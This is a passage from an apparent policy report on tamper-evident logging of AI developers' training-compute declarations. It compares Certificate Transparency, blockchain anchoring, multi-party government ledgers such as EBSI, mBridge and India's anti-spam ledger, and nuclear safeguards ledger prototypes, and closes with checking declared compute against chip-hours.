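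Outsiders have found very small errors in logs. In June 2021 Ayer's monitoring service calculated a root from the first 65,569,149 entries of a log called Yeti 2022, and it didn't match the one the operator had signed. One bit had flipped in the hash of an entry. The operator couldn't repair the damage because it would have had to find data that matched the corrupted hash, which SHA-256 is designed to prevent. Ayer blames cosmic rays for two of the failures.

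Other failures followed in 2025. *DigiCert working to address log issues* (Blevins, 2025) reported that an overloaded database had left one of DigiCert's logs with missing entries. *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025) announced the retirement of another after unrecoverable errors. *Retire halloumi2026h2* (van Pelt, 2025) recorded that a software bug had put incorrect data into a log run by the Swiss network company IPng, which replaced the log.

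Websites could keep working after these retirements because Chrome still counts timestamps that a log issued before it retired, as long as the certificate has at least one from a log in good standing. An AI log could do the same if A filed each declaration with two operators. But certificate logs are much easier to maintain in one respect, because each new log accepts only certificates that expire within a set period, and its operator can close it after that period. The European compute files have to last ten years, so somebody besides O would have to keep full copies.

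### The rules in 2026 and the arrival of witnesses

Laurie and colleagues published version 2.0 of Certificate Transparency as an experimental standard to replace the 2013 original, but Chrome's log policy still refers to the original. Since April 2025, Chrome has also accepted a newer design that serves the log as static files and allows at most one minute between the promise to log a certificate and its entry in the log. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, reported that three operators already had such logs in Chrome and proposed that certificates should no longer need a timestamp from an old-style log. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit certificate authority, has since shut down its old-style logs (*Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*).

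Logging has become more complete. DigiCert (2026) announced that from 1 June it would log every public certificate, even test ones, because of Google's rules for certificate authorities. Google also runs a program that checks whether the logs are available, contain what they should and stay consistent (Acer, 2025, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*). Logs must be available 99% of the time, and Chrome's engineers aim to respond to incidents within 24 hours.

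None of this requires witnesses, and witnessing was still at an early stage in 2026. In April, Google offered one witness for development and one for staging, the last step before full service, and was preparing one for production. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists a staging witness and a testing witness, the latter with support promised until December 2029. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* says that its witness has "decent odds of encountering bugs" and that nobody gets paged if it fails. A log operator can therefore try the method today, but the AI parties would probably have to arrange and pay for reliable witnesses themselves.

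The next generation of certificates may change this, mainly to limit certificate size rather than to prevent split views. Signatures that resist quantum computers are large, and switching to them directly would make the signatures and keys sent with a certificate about eight times bigger, according to a presentation at Transparency.dev. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, avoids most of that increase. Each authority keeps a log of everything it issues and signs the root. Other parties check that the log is operating correctly and add their signatures, and some also keep copies. The certificate then consists of the entry, its inclusion proof and these signatures.

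In this design, the party under scrutiny runs the log, as if developer A kept the record of its own training runs. This is acceptable because outsiders sign the log and keep copies of it. A browser also receives proof that the certificate is in the log, instead of only a promise, as it does now.

Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes a trial with Cloudflare on real internet traffic, in which every new certificate has a traditional one as a fallback. Google plans to bring in established log operators in early 2027 and to finish preparing a separate programme for authorities later that year. Google's *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* requires test participants to run a mirror, a full copy of the log that also signs its roots. Let's Encrypt was aiming for a test service in late 2026 and a production-ready one in 2027.

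### Publishing a root where the operator can't change it

Anchoring is simpler than witnessing. O publishes each root somewhere it does not control, such as a newspaper or a public blockchain, and readers compare it with the root they received. If X and Y check the same place, they will detect a split view. But nobody checks a consistency proof before publication, so O could anchor a rewritten log, and readers would have to notice that the new log doesn't extend the old one.

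Readers also have to know which anchor is genuine. Konashevych and Poblet point out that anybody can put a hash on a public blockchain and that the transaction doesn't identify its author. The publisher needs an address people know is its own, or a signature inside the data.

Estonia has the longest experience of any government. Since 2012 it has used a service from the company Guardtime to protect registries that include health, property and court records. The registries send hashes and keep the records themselves. Every second the service combines the new hashes into a tree, and Guardtime periodically prints a hash that covers the results in newspapers such as the *Financial Times*. An Estonian court can therefore establish that a medical record existed in a given form at a given second, even if it distrusts both the hospital and Guardtime. The court can't tell from the hash whether the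 diagnosis was right, or whether the hospital has produced the latest version. Konashevych and Poblet mention a separate project, "notarisation on the blockchain", which Estonia launched with the company BitNation in 2016 and which had no legal force.

Georgia's public registry agency worked with Bitfury, the company that also supplied the Ukrainian project described earlier. The agency records hashes of land titles on a permissioned ledger and anchors the ledger in Bitcoin. An owner who has kept a title document can prove that it matches what the agency recorded on a certain date, and a corrupt official can't replace the entry without detection. But the agency still decides who owns the land, so the official can register a false sale, and the system will protect that entry like any other.

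On 28 August 2025 the US Department of Commerce published a hash of its second-quarter GDP release on nine public blockchains, including Bitcoin and Ethereum. Anyone with a copy of the release can use the hash to check that it matches the one published in August. The release put growth at an annual rate of 3.3%, which the department revised to 3.8% in September. The revision did not invalidate the hash, which shows only what the department published, not whether the growth figure was right. Thousands of people had saved the release within minutes, so the department would have had trouble altering it unnoticed even without the hash. A hash of A's compute file would be far more useful, since A may have the only copy.

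### Existing logs of AI software

Some companies already log the software that runs their AI services. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes a measurement (in effect a hash) of each software version in a log it runs itself. Like the browser, the phone refuses whatever isn't logged, so it sends data only to a server that can prove, through its hardware, that it is running a version in the log. Apple also releases the software for outside researchers to inspect. But Apple makes the phone, the server and the log, so users depend on those researchers to notice if the published software does something it shouldn't.

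Meta's Private Processing, which it announced in 2025 for AI features in WhatsApp, works similarly, except that a third party keeps the ledger of approved software. Meta would need that party's help to remove an entry or show one user a different version of the ledger. Neither company's log covers how a model was trained.

Sigstore is closer to a release record. This open-source Linux Foundation project lets developers sign software with an ordinary online identity and records each signing in a public log. In April 2025 it released version 1.0 of a tool for signing AI models. The tool hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes, so a customer can check that a download matches what the developer signed. Developers can also search the log for signatures made in their name. The signature doesn't show that the model is safe or that its maker tested it. Beshane takes Sigstore as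 evidence that signatures are useful in practice only alongside verified identities and public records that people can monitor.

The IETF's supply-chain work, SCITT, would allow more kinds of statement. Under *SCITT Architecture* (2023), an early draft, a company signs a statement about a product and registers it in an append-only log, and can then prove the registration to anybody. For the AI log, the statement could be a compute declaration or a test report. SCITT is a set of specifications, so each community has to choose an operator and decide what to accept.

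| System | Who runs the log | Who checks it | What an entry can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute | Apple | Apple's devices and outside researchers | Which software a server may run |
| Private Processing | A third party, for Meta | Users' phones and outside researchers | Which software a server may run |
| Sigstore model signing | An open-source project | Anyone who monitors the public log | Who signed a model's files, and when |
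| SCITT | Whoever sets up a service | Anyone who verifies its proofs | Who registered a statement |

A newer draft, IETF's *CLL* (2026), covers a company that keeps its own log and has outsiders witness the roots. Under the draft, the company should add each entry when it produces the record, because assembling the log at the end of a period "permits curation that no later verification can detect". Developer A could otherwise wait until a training run was over, leave out the checkpoints that looked bad, and log the rest in order. If A has to log each checkpoint on the day it saves it, A must decide what to leave out before it knows how the run will end.

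## What happened when several governments or rival firms shared a ledger

A ledger with seven validators and a log with outside witnesses both need organisations with different interests to take part for years. Governments and companies have tried this with other kinds of records since the mid-2010s. Most projects never got past a trial, so only a few cases show who ended up in control.

By 2020, public bodies in dozens of countries had started hundreds of blockchain projects. *The uncertain promise of blockchain for government* (Lindman, Berryhill and colleagues, 2020), a working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, found few successes among them and few services with actual users. The paper describes much of its evidence as anecdotal, partly because governments publicise launches more than closures. Anyone counting press reports will therefore overestimate how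 many projects survive.

A year earlier, the European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, had compared seven pioneering projects, including Georgia's land titles and a voucher scheme in the Dutch city of Groningen, and similarly concluded that blockchain had not yet transformed public services. The centre then built an inventory, which held 167 cases according to the Commission's *European Landscape on the Use of Blockchain Technology by the Public Sector* (2022).

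A later review by the European Commission (2024) covered 270 cases, with data up to May of that year. About 64% (roughly 173) were pilots and 17% (roughly 46) were in full use. In the same database, 42% of 1,295 AI projects were pilots and 40% were in full use. According to the review, its sample is not statistically representative and can't support firm comparisons between technologies, so the gap between 17% and 40% is only suggestive. Cross-border projects were the least advanced, with 79% still pilots across all technologies.

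None of these surveys separates projects run by one body from projects run by several. Vadgama and Tasca (2020), in *An Analysis of Blockchain Adoption in Supply Chains Between 2010 and 2020*, come closer. They collected 271 projects for tracking goods, up to June 2020, and recorded who led each one. Their percentages convert into these numbers of projects:

| Who led the project | Projects | In production | Failed | Still in development or pilot |
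|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-ups | 174 | 50 | 15 | 109 |
| Listed companies | 47 | 8 | 5 | 34 |
| Consortia | 40 | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| Governments | 10 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| **Total** | **271** | **63** | **26** | **182** |

The consortia are the closest equivalent to the AI log. Only four of the 40 reached production, compared with 50 of the 174 start-up projects. A start-up can launch a product without first getting a dozen competitors to agree on it. But the consortia had less time, because start-ups led every project founded in 2014 and 2015, and other organisations only began leading projects in 2016. The ten government projects are too few to give a meaningful success rate, since one more success would have doubled it.

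### Unused ledgers and untrustworthy ones

These counts measure adoption and show very little about whether a ledger gives its members more reason to trust a record. If the seven parties to the AI log spent three years negotiating and then gave up, nobody would have learned whether a quorum of five protects developer A's declaration. Conversely, Moscow's voting ledger had about 1.9 million users in 2021, but the losing candidates couldn't check the count.

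Even "production" is a weak measure. Vadgama and Tasca use the word for a project deployed in industry that customers can buy and use, and count a project as failed if it has published no update for more than a year. Neither definition depends on whether anyone tampered with a record. In Europe, countries with clear rules on digital assets and good access to EU funding have tended to start more public blockchain projects, and those conditions have nothing to do with how much the participants distrust one another.

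Sometimes the two kinds of failure are connected. In 2018 the shipping company Maersk and IBM launched TradeLens, a platform on which shipping lines, ports and customs offices could share documents. Maersk's rivals MSC and CMA CGM joined, but in late 2022 the founders announced they would close it because it had not achieved full industry collaboration. Competitors had worried from the start about joining a platform that Maersk partly controlled, though nobody had accused the founders of altering records. So doubts about control may have kept adoption low even though the ledger worked.

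Lindman and colleagues suggest asking whether a service would be unworkable without blockchain, a stricter test than adoption. Hardly any public project could pass it. For a shared audit log, more useful evidence would be an incident in which one member attempted an improper entry or change, and the other validators rejected it or a member used its own copy to expose it. The absence of such incidents is hard to interpret, because the ledger may have deterred everybody, nobody may have had a reason to cheat, or nobody may have looked.

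Four shared ledgers have enough public documentation to examine who validates entries, who can read them, who can change the rules, and whether each ledger ever exposed or prevented wrongdoing.

### EBSI, where one body admits the validators

The European Blockchain Services Infrastructure (EBSI) helps organisations in one European country check documents from another. For example, if a graduate of a Portuguese university applies for a job in Belgium with a digitally signed diploma, the employer's software checks the ledger to see whether the university is an accredited issuer. The ledger stores information about issuers and document formats, but no diplomas or personal data.

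Organisations across Europe host EBSI's computers, or nodes. Some nodes are validators, and the rest only keep a copy of the ledger. According to EBSI, any organisation in the 27 EU countries, Norway or Liechtenstein may apply to host either kind, and a host can later ask the help desk to turn an ordinary node into a validator. The host first needs the endorsement of Europeum, the public body that runs the network, and must accept the network's operating rules and service standards.

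EBSI's *Operated by Europeum-EDIC* calls Europeum the "sole operator". Europeum governs and maintains the live network. It also manages the admission of node hosts and of the organisations whose documents the network recognises. It is a central operator in the sense used for the AI log because it alone controls membership.

The number of validators doesn't change that. The Linux Foundation reports up to 40 nodes in EBSI's development and testing environments. If 40 validators ran one network under EBSI's voting procedure, they could tolerate 13 faulty ones, and a block would need 27 signatures. An outside attacker would have to corrupt at least 14 organisations to split the ledger. Europeum could do it more easily because it decides which organisations run the validators.

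But Europeum has several owners. The EU established it in May 2024 as a separate legal body that operates independently of the Commission, and an assembly of its member states directs it. Nine countries founded it, and Poland and Spain brought the number to 11, according to the European Commission's *Progress report on multi-country projects* (2026). The governments share control through this ordinary assembly, not through the validators. Organisations in the other 18 eligible countries can host a node, but their governments have no vote on the rules.

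Under a similar arrangement for the AI log, regulators X, Y and Z would set up a joint agency to admit validators. Developers A to D could each run a validator and check every block, but they would have no say in who else joined. Developer B might reasonably ask why it should pay for a validator when the agency could later admit enough of its own allies to outvote it.

LACNet, a non-profit founded in 2021, operates networks for governments and companies in Latin America. Two regional internet bodies, LACNIC and RedCLARA, created it with the innovation laboratory of the Inter-American Development Bank. The Linux Foundation describes LACNet as orchestrating the network "without controlling it", but also reports that LACNet provides the governance. This gives LACNet a form of control, because it sets security requirements for validators and for the boot nodes, the computers through which new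 members find the network.

EBSI has had little time to expose any wrongdoing. Its director started work in October 2025, and the Commission finished handing over the network by the end of March 2026. The production phase was due to begin in the second quarter. More than 350 organisations had already taken part in pilots. EBSI's team leader, José Manuel Panizo Plaza, said the biggest challenge was broad adoption and compatibility between national systems.

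Once the network is widely used, employers will probably use it to catch some fake diplomas. That would show that a reliable list of universities is useful, but a single agency could also sign and publish one. Spreading the validators across Europe would matter only if someone with power over the list, such as a ministry protecting a fraudulent college, tried to change it and the other validator operators refused.

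### Brazil's equal votes and founders' veto

Rede Blockchain Brasil, the Brazilian public-sector network, gives its members more power than EBSI gives its node hosts. Only government and non-profit institutions may take part, and every member with a validator has an equal vote, whether it is a federal, state or municipal body. The two founders, the federal audit court and the development bank BNDES, also have a veto, which the Linux Foundation describes as temporary.

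Siqueira and colleagues describe three classes of member. The two founders are sponsors, who can also break ties. Associated members vote and may run validators. Partners can submit entries and propose projects but can't vote. The study isn't entirely consistent about who runs the validators, since another passage describes the sponsors as managing them. If that is literally true, the network would have at most two controllers, however many machines it had.

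A veto is a narrower power than Europeum's. The audit court could use it to stop the members from admitting a new validator or changing the voting rules, but it couldn't rewrite an entry, because a block still needs signatures from a quorum. A veto can also protect the smaller members. In the AI log, the four developers could vote regulator Z off the ledger under the default settings, but X could have blocked that if it held a veto.

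The founders' temporary veto could become permanent if ending it counts as a decision like any other, because they could veto that decision too. To prevent this, the members would need a fixed end date or a rule that lets them end the veto without the founders' consent.

Outsiders have used the network's open reading rules. *Integração à rede blockchain Brasil* (Britto, 2025) describes setting up an observer node at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul and using it to examine programs on the network. Siqueira and colleagues do not list the university among the participants.

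The participants planned several uses that could reveal misconduct. The state government of Maranhão would record its contracts for anyone to audit, Minas Gerais would make its contracts traceable in real time, and the municipality of Araguaína would track tax and service data. A contractor who noticed a change to a public contract after signature could point to the earlier version. The ledger would not expose a price that an official and a contractor had inflated before recording it.

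Siqueira and colleagues' account, published in July 2026, describes the network as still in its pilot phase. The pilot began on 22 August 2024, with full operation planned for 2026. Their main evidence is a set of 582 short coded phrases from a transcript of the launch event, so it documents the founders' hopes. They conclude that the network will not reduce corruption automatically and that many local governments lack the skills and systems to use it. The study doesn't report a case in which the ledger exposed a corrupt contract or a validator refused a false one.

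### mBridge, where each founding central bank ran a validator

mBridge is a platform on which commercial banks in different countries pay each other in digital money from their central banks. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, developed it from 2021 with the monetary authorities of Hong Kong, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates and the digital currency institute of China's central bank. Saudi Arabia's central bank joined in 2024.

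Bouguelli and De Conti (2025), in *Building bridges or competing in a payments arms race*, give the example of a Thai company buying equipment from China:

1. The company's bank asks the Bank of Thailand for digital baht. The central bank issues them and takes the same amount from the bank's ordinary reserves.
2. The Thai bank exchanges the baht for digital yuan with a currency dealer.
3. It sends the yuan to the supplier's bank in China.
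4. The Chinese bank returns the yuan to China's central bank, receives ordinary reserves and credits the supplier.

Payments that usually took three to five days took seconds in the 2022 trial. Validators are useful here because these payments need an agreed order, unlike most entries in the AI log.

During that six-week trial, 20 commercial banks settled $22 million. The ledger ran centrally on a cloud service in Hong Kong, so the central banks had the same weakness as the five AI validators on one host. By mid-2024, two years later, they had corrected this by having each of the four founding authorities run its own validating node, according to BIS. A steering committee had also written a rulebook.

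If mBridge follows the usual rule, a payment needs signatures from three of the four validators. China's central bank and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority could then stop the ledger together, but they couldn't confirm a payment without Thailand or the Emirates. It is debatable whether the two institutions are independent, because Hong Kong has its own currency but Beijing has ultimate authority over the territory.

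Payment details go only to the banks involved and their central banks. The Bank of Thailand can therefore help run the ledger without learning who paid whom between China and the Emirates, which is close to what AI developers would want. The rules are less clear, and Bouguelli and De Conti list questions a full-scale platform would have to settle, including which country's law applies, who makes decisions, how members resolve disputes and what a new participant must do to join.

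In October 2024 BIS announced that it was leaving. It said the project was mature enough to hand over to its partners, and its general manager, Agustín Carstens, denied any political motive. Bouguelli and De Conti think geopolitics probably played a part. The announcement came a week after a summit of the BRICS group, which includes Russia and China, where participants had promoted a similar platform as an alternative to the dollar. The founding validators belonged to the four monetary authorities, so the handover left them in place, but it removed the only developer of the platform that had no currency of its own on it.

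mBridge grew quickly afterwards. By January 2026 it had handled more than 4,000 payments worth about $55.5 billion, roughly 2,500 times the value in the 2022 trial. The digital yuan made up about 95% of the total, according to The Block's *China-led cross-border CBDC platform mBridge surges past $55 billion in transaction volume* (2026), which cites Reuters and the Atlantic Council, a US think tank.

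#### Why 95% of payments is not 95% of the control

Each mBridge validator gets one vote, whether its currency accounts for 95% of the payments or 1%, so the share of payments banks made in China's currency does not show that China runs the platform. In the AI log, developer A could likewise file 95% of the entries and still have only one of the seven validators.

The platform's design also pushes payments towards the yuan. In the Thai example, the importer starts with baht, but the exporter's bank needs yuan because it can turn its digital money back into reserves only at China's central bank. A platform that mostly handled payments to Chinese exporters would have a very high yuan share even if every central bank had equal power over its rules.

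The share does give China bargaining power. Without the digital yuan, total payments to January 2026 would have been about $2.8 billion, so a Chinese threat to leave would carry great weight with the other members. To show that this power amounted to control, one would want evidence that China had changed the rulebook against the other members' wishes, chosen which banks could join, or written software that the others had no practical way to refuse.

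mBridge can exchange two currencies in a single step, so that either both sides of a trade go through or neither does. This prevents a dealer from taking the baht and then failing to deliver the yuan. But the protection comes from the program that settles the trade, and a single trusted operator could run the same program.

Shared validation would help if a central bank tried to reverse a completed payment, but neither BIS nor Bouguelli and De Conti report such an attempt. The validators also can't check whether digital yuan are backed by reserves. Each digital yuan is a claim on reserves that China's central bank has set aside in its own books, which the Bank of Thailand's validator doesn't see. If China's central bank issued digital yuan without setting aside the reserves, the other validators could confirm every later payment correctly and not notice.

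### India's ledger against spam messages

India's telecom operators are the closest match to rival AI developers under a regulator. They compete for the same customers, they rely on each other's records, and the law requires them to take part. In July 2018 the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) ordered them to use distributed ledgers to control unwanted commercial calls and messages. Low adoption was therefore never the problem it was elsewhere, at least among companies that wanted to send messages legally.

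A bank that wants to text its customers first registers with an operator and proves its identity. It then registers a header (the short name that appears as the sender) and a template for each kind of message, with blanks for details such as an amount or a one-time password. Marketing firms that send messages for other businesses also register. The operators share these registrations, so a fraudster can't register the bank's header with another operator.

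Customers can record which kinds of advertising they refuse, and businesses can record a customer's consent to hear from them. Before delivering a message, the operator checks it against the registered header and template and, for advertising, the customer's preferences and consents. It blocks messages that fail, a process the industry calls scrubbing. This makes registration necessary, just as browsers make logging necessary by rejecting unlogged certificates.

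When operators began checking templates on 8 March 2021, many businesses had not registered theirs properly, and people across the country stopped receiving one-time passwords for banking and other services. The next day, TRAI suspended the checks for a week. The ledger could therefore stop messages on a huge scale, and one regulator could suspend the rule within a day.

Complaints give the operators a way to check one another. If a customer of operator P receives spam from a number on operator Q's network, P records the complaint and passes it to Q, which has to investigate its own customer. Q may be reluctant to investigate because the sender pays it. But P has a record of the complaint and annoyed customers who give it a reason to follow up, so Q can't drop the complaint unnoticed.

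TRAI can get its way without voting alongside the operators, because it writes the regulations, can order changes to the operators' codes of practice, demands reports from them and can inspect their records. It can see from the shared registrations who has registered and under what name, but it still depends largely on complaints and the operators' reports to find out how much spam people receive.

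The regulator evidently doubted some of those reports. In February 2025, when a shared ledger had already been running for years, it still needed to amend its rules to fine operators that misreport the amount of spam. The fines start at 200,000 rupees for a first violation and rise to a million for each one after the second.

#### Senders who stayed outside

The ledger's biggest gap is that spammers can avoid registering by using ordinary phone numbers. Anyone can buy these numbers and call or text from them as a private person would, with no header or template to check. TRAI reported more than 790,000 complaints against such unregistered marketers in the first half of 2024.

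In August 2024 India's telecom regulator, TRAI, ordered operators to disconnect all the phone lines of an offending sender and blacklist it for two years. The operator that caught the sender had to tell the others within 24 hours through the shared ledger, and they had to cut the sender off too. By early September the operators had blacklisted more than 50 organisations and disconnected over 275,000 numbers and other lines. In November 2025 TRAI put the total over the previous year at about 2.1 million numbers and 100,000 senders.

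The shared record helped here, because without it a spammer cut off by one operator could have bought new lines from a competitor the same afternoon. But the ledger only spread news of offences that had already been discovered, mostly through complaints from people who received the calls.

Monthly complaints fell 20%, from about 189,000 in August 2024 to 151,000 in October, but the average for the first half of the year was only about 132,000. If the two counts cover the same kinds of complaint, October was still worse than the first-half average, and August may have been a peak. Disconnections are no better as a measure of success, because a rising total could mean either tougher enforcement or more spam.

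Complaint counts also leave out people who just delete the message, and they depend on how easy it is to complain. The February 2025 rules gave customers seven days to report a message instead of three. They also required operators to act after five complaints in ten days, instead of ten complaints in seven days. Both changes could raise the recorded figures even if the amount of spam stayed the same.

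Registration didn't prevent misuse either. In February 2023 TRAI told operators to verify all registered headers and templates again, because some marketers were misusing ones that belonged to other businesses. The messages passed the checks because the header was real and the text fitted the template. Rules in force from December 2024 made businesses declare every marketing firm between them and the operator, so that investigators could see where an improper message had entered the chain.

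Consent has been harder to establish. Many businesses relied on permission that customers had supposedly given on paper or in a shop, and operators could not confirm it. In 2025 TRAI and India's central bank began a pilot with selected banks to collect consent digitally, so that the entry would come from the customer rather than the advertiser.

### How often shared validation meant shared control

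| Ledger | Who runs the validators or shared nodes | Who controls membership or rules | Did the validators share that control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBSI | Organisations across Europe | Europeum, under an assembly of 11 states | No, although the states share control of Europeum |
| Rede Blockchain Brasil | Public and non-profit members | The voting members, subject to the founders' veto | Partly |
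| mBridge | Four founding monetary authorities, as of mid-2024 | A steering committee with a rulebook | Probably, but the division of votes is unclear |
| India's spam ledger | Competing telecom operators | TRAI | No |

None of the four networks gave its validators a clear and equal say over the rules. mBridge may come closest, and the Brazilian network could overtake it if its founders give up their veto. Four well-documented cases can't establish how common this is among shared ledgers in general, but they do show that spreading validators among independent organisations is fairly easy and does little to determine who admits new validators.

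The special powers also had different purposes. TRAI regulates the operators and was never meant to be their equal. The Brazilian founders belong to the network in which they hold a veto, and Europeum is accountable to its member states for a public service. Each network needed someone to start it, decide who could join and take responsibility when it failed, and the participants gave that job to one or two bodies before they had any experience of sharing it.

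## False and missing entries: nuclear accounting compared with AI training

Even independent validators can't see everything behind an entry. The Bank of Thailand can't see the reserves that back a digital yuan, and India's telecom operators can't look up a spammer who never registered. Failures like these lead to a fourth view of the AI log, that who keeps it matters less than whether its entries are true and complete.

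*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that an inspector has to establish that a developer's declarations about its use of computing power are accurate, that the declared uses are within the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses. The system is about as strong as its weakest part, because a developer that wants to cheat will do so wherever it is least likely to be caught.

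The weakest part of the AI log is the original declaration. Developer A needs four accomplices among the seven parties to change an entry from 2.4 × 10²⁵ to 2.4 × 10²⁴ in 2028, but it can falsely declare the lower figure at the start without any help. On this view, regulators who pay for independent validators before they can test a declaration are strengthening the wrong part of the system.

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with false and missing entries for decades. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) treats their work as a precedent for monitoring AI training. Researchers have also built prototypes of shared nuclear ledgers, including one whose members closely resemble those of the AI log.

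### One shipment on a Finnish ledger

Nuclear safeguards are the reports, measurements and inspections used to check whether anyone has diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses. In Finland, nuclear operators report to the European Commission, which runs the regional inspectorate Euratom. The national regulator, STUK, keeps its own database, SAFKA, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects worldwide, keeps another. The three inspectorates don't compare the balances in their databases, so a mistake can go unnoticed for a long time.

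In 2019 STUK began working with the Stimson Center (a research institute in Washington) and the University of New South Wales on a shared ledger. They launched the prototype, SLAFKA (from "shared ledger SAFKA"), in Helsinki in March 2020. It ran on Hyperledger Fabric and had six fictional members: two power companies (FTPower and PVO), an organization that would bury spent fuel (DGROrg), and a national, a regional and a world regulator.

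SLAFKA records the owner and location of each batch of material, and the weight of each element in it. For example, FTPower might send PVO a batch containing 500 kg of uranium.

1. FTPower enters the batch's name and names PVO as the recipient. The ledger's program checks that FTPower owns the batch, then marks it as in transit.
2. PVO receives a notice. It can view the batch but can't yet change anything in the record.
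3. When the material arrives, PVO enters a receipt and the new location, and becomes the owner.
4. If PVO weighs the uranium and finds only 495 kg, it enters a separate remeasurement, and the ledger keeps both figures.
5. A regulator inspects the batch and marks it as verified. Any later change to the batch removes the mark.

A shortfall stays visible because PVO can't adjust the shipment record to match what it received. If the batch never arrives, the ledger still lists it as in transit until somebody asks where it is. The two companies also have opposing interests. FTPower wants PVO to sign for all 500 kg, while PVO doesn't want to be held responsible for uranium it never received.

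Some entries on SLAFKA have no second party. When an operator puts fuel in a reactor, some of the uranium-235 burns up and plutonium forms, and the operator alone records both changes. An importer enters the details of its own delivery. For an export, the ledger assigns the batch to the national regulator with a code for the destination country, because the foreign buyer isn't a member and the ledger can't delete the batch. Inspectors have to rely on measurement, physics and foreign records for these entries, much as they would for AI.

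### What the prototypes left out

Hyperledger Fabric lets members set an endorsement policy, a rule about who must approve an entry before the ledger accepts it. SLAFKA had six members but no endorsement policy. Only the computer that proposed an entry confirmed that it was valid, which is a quorum of one in the terms used for the AI log. The user interface blocked entries that broke the rules, but in theory a member could bypass it and approve its own invalid entry.

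SLAFKA's designers left the policies out partly because nobody had worked out what they should be for nuclear accounts, including whether a regulator should sign as well as the receiver. They also set no security requirements, since SLAFKA was a public demonstration with invented data. It therefore shows that software can represent nuclear operators and several levels of regulator, but did not test whether rival members could stop one another from cheating.

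The designers also wrote that wrong information remains wrong on a blockchain and that inspectors would still have to visit. STUK carries out about 40 inspections a year. A shared ledger might help STUK choose where to inspect, because regulators could see changes as operators entered them instead of waiting 30 to 60 days for a report. But operators check and reconcile their figures before reporting each month, so live entries would make it unclear which figure is official. An AI developer still adding up its training compute would have the same problem.

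The US Sandia National Laboratories built a ledger to track steel cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. Industry uses about 100,000 of these cylinders, and it can take weeks to notice that one is missing. *Prototype Distributed Ledger Technology of UF6 Cylinder Tracking in Ethereum* (Pattengale and Farley, 2019) describes a test with 75,000 simulated shipments and receipts, roughly six months' worth. Each shipment should have a matching receipt, so the ledger could show at the end of the test that 106 cylinders were still in transit.

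Pattengale and Farley say that an ordinary database could do essentially the same things as their ledger. They think the ledger's main value is that it gives facilities less opportunity to alter shared records to hide a diversion. But they would make the IAEA the central authority over membership, so the ledger would have a central operator by design. They also suggest linking it to TradeLens, the shipping platform that Maersk and IBM later closed.

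### Whether nuclear authorities would use one

In June 2019, 15 participants from nine IAEA member states, along with technology companies and researchers, met at a workshop in Vienna to discuss whether member states would accept such ledgers. *Evaluating Member State Acceptance of Blockchain for Nuclear Safeguards* (Frazar, Vestergaard and colleagues, 2019) reports that the share of surveyed attendees who thought the technology offered significant benefits for safeguards rose from 45% before the workshop to 100% after it.

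We can learn little about governments from that result, because the organisers were researching the technology themselves and the two days included lessons on how it works. The participants' doubts are more informative. They considered the legal obstacles manageable but expected political difficulties at the IAEA. At first 76% thought the IAEA was best placed to pay for research, but by the end 76% thought national authorities should lead. Operators were wary of live reporting.

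The IAEA had just spent five years and 41 million euros modernising its information systems, and some states still sent their reports on paper or CD. Frazar and colleagues thought acceptance could take almost a decade. The pandemic had prevented a visit, but SLAFKA's team still planned to demonstrate its prototype to Euratom, whose agreement Finland would need. Sandia's team hoped to show its ledger to the IAEA. Neither prototype appears to have held real nuclear accounts.

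### Why a training run is harder to audit than a shipment

Nuclear accounts have to balance. Suppose FTPower starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium in storage, receives 200 kg and ships 500 kg:

1,000 + 200 − 500 = 700 kg

If inspectors weigh the stock and find 650 kg, 50 kg is missing or somebody measured badly. FTPower can't hide the loss by recording a shipment of 550 kg, because PVO's receipt would show 500 kg. If PVO agreed to lie too, its own stock would be 50 kg short.

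Now suppose developer A falsely declares 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations. Nobody receives the operations, so no second record exists to contradict the first. The computation also leaves no material to weigh. Inspectors could count the finished model's parameters, but they couldn't work out from that count how much text A had trained it on. A can also copy the model to another site without removing it from the first, which is impossible with uranium.

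A is therefore the only party giving an account, and any sound log will preserve A's false declaration unchanged. The log's signatures and proofs would even help A by making an unchecked figure look checked.

Chip time in AI training does have to balance, though. A chip can't spend the same hour on two full-speed training runs. If A has 20,000 chips for 35 days, it has 16.8 million chip-hours, and its declared work, undeclared work and idle time must add up to that total. Baker and colleagues consider computing power easier to account for than AI's other inputs. Data and algorithms fit on small devices that are easy to hide, and electricity has many other uses, but large AI systems need thousands of specialised chips in one or more data centres.

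### Comparing a declaration with the chips

The check starts with an inventory of A's chips. Shavit proposes an international directory of chip owners. Fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable chips in 2023, so monitors could count their output and track each chip by serial number through packaging and sale. Inspectors would then visit a random sample of chips to confirm that each was at its listed location.

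A chip sale has the same structure as a uranium shipment. The seller records it, the buyer confirms it, and an inspector can check the serial number. If a seller claims to have sold the same chip to two buyers, the order of the transfers also matters. SLAFKA and ledgers whose validators agree on the order of entries are therefore better models for a chip directory than for a log of training runs.

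Suppose the directory shows that A has 20,000 chips at one site, each rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that meters show they were busy for 35 days. That is 3.024 million seconds, so the most they could have done is

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 3.024 × 10⁶ ≈ 6.0 × 10²⁵ operations

Training never reaches the rated speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. X can compare the share of rated speed that A's declaration implies with the share developers normally achieve.

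| A declares | Implied share of rated speed | What regulator X can infer |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 × 10²⁵ | 116% | Impossible with these chips |
| 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 40% | Plausible |
| 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 30% | Also plausible |
| 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 4% | Too low for a well-run training run |

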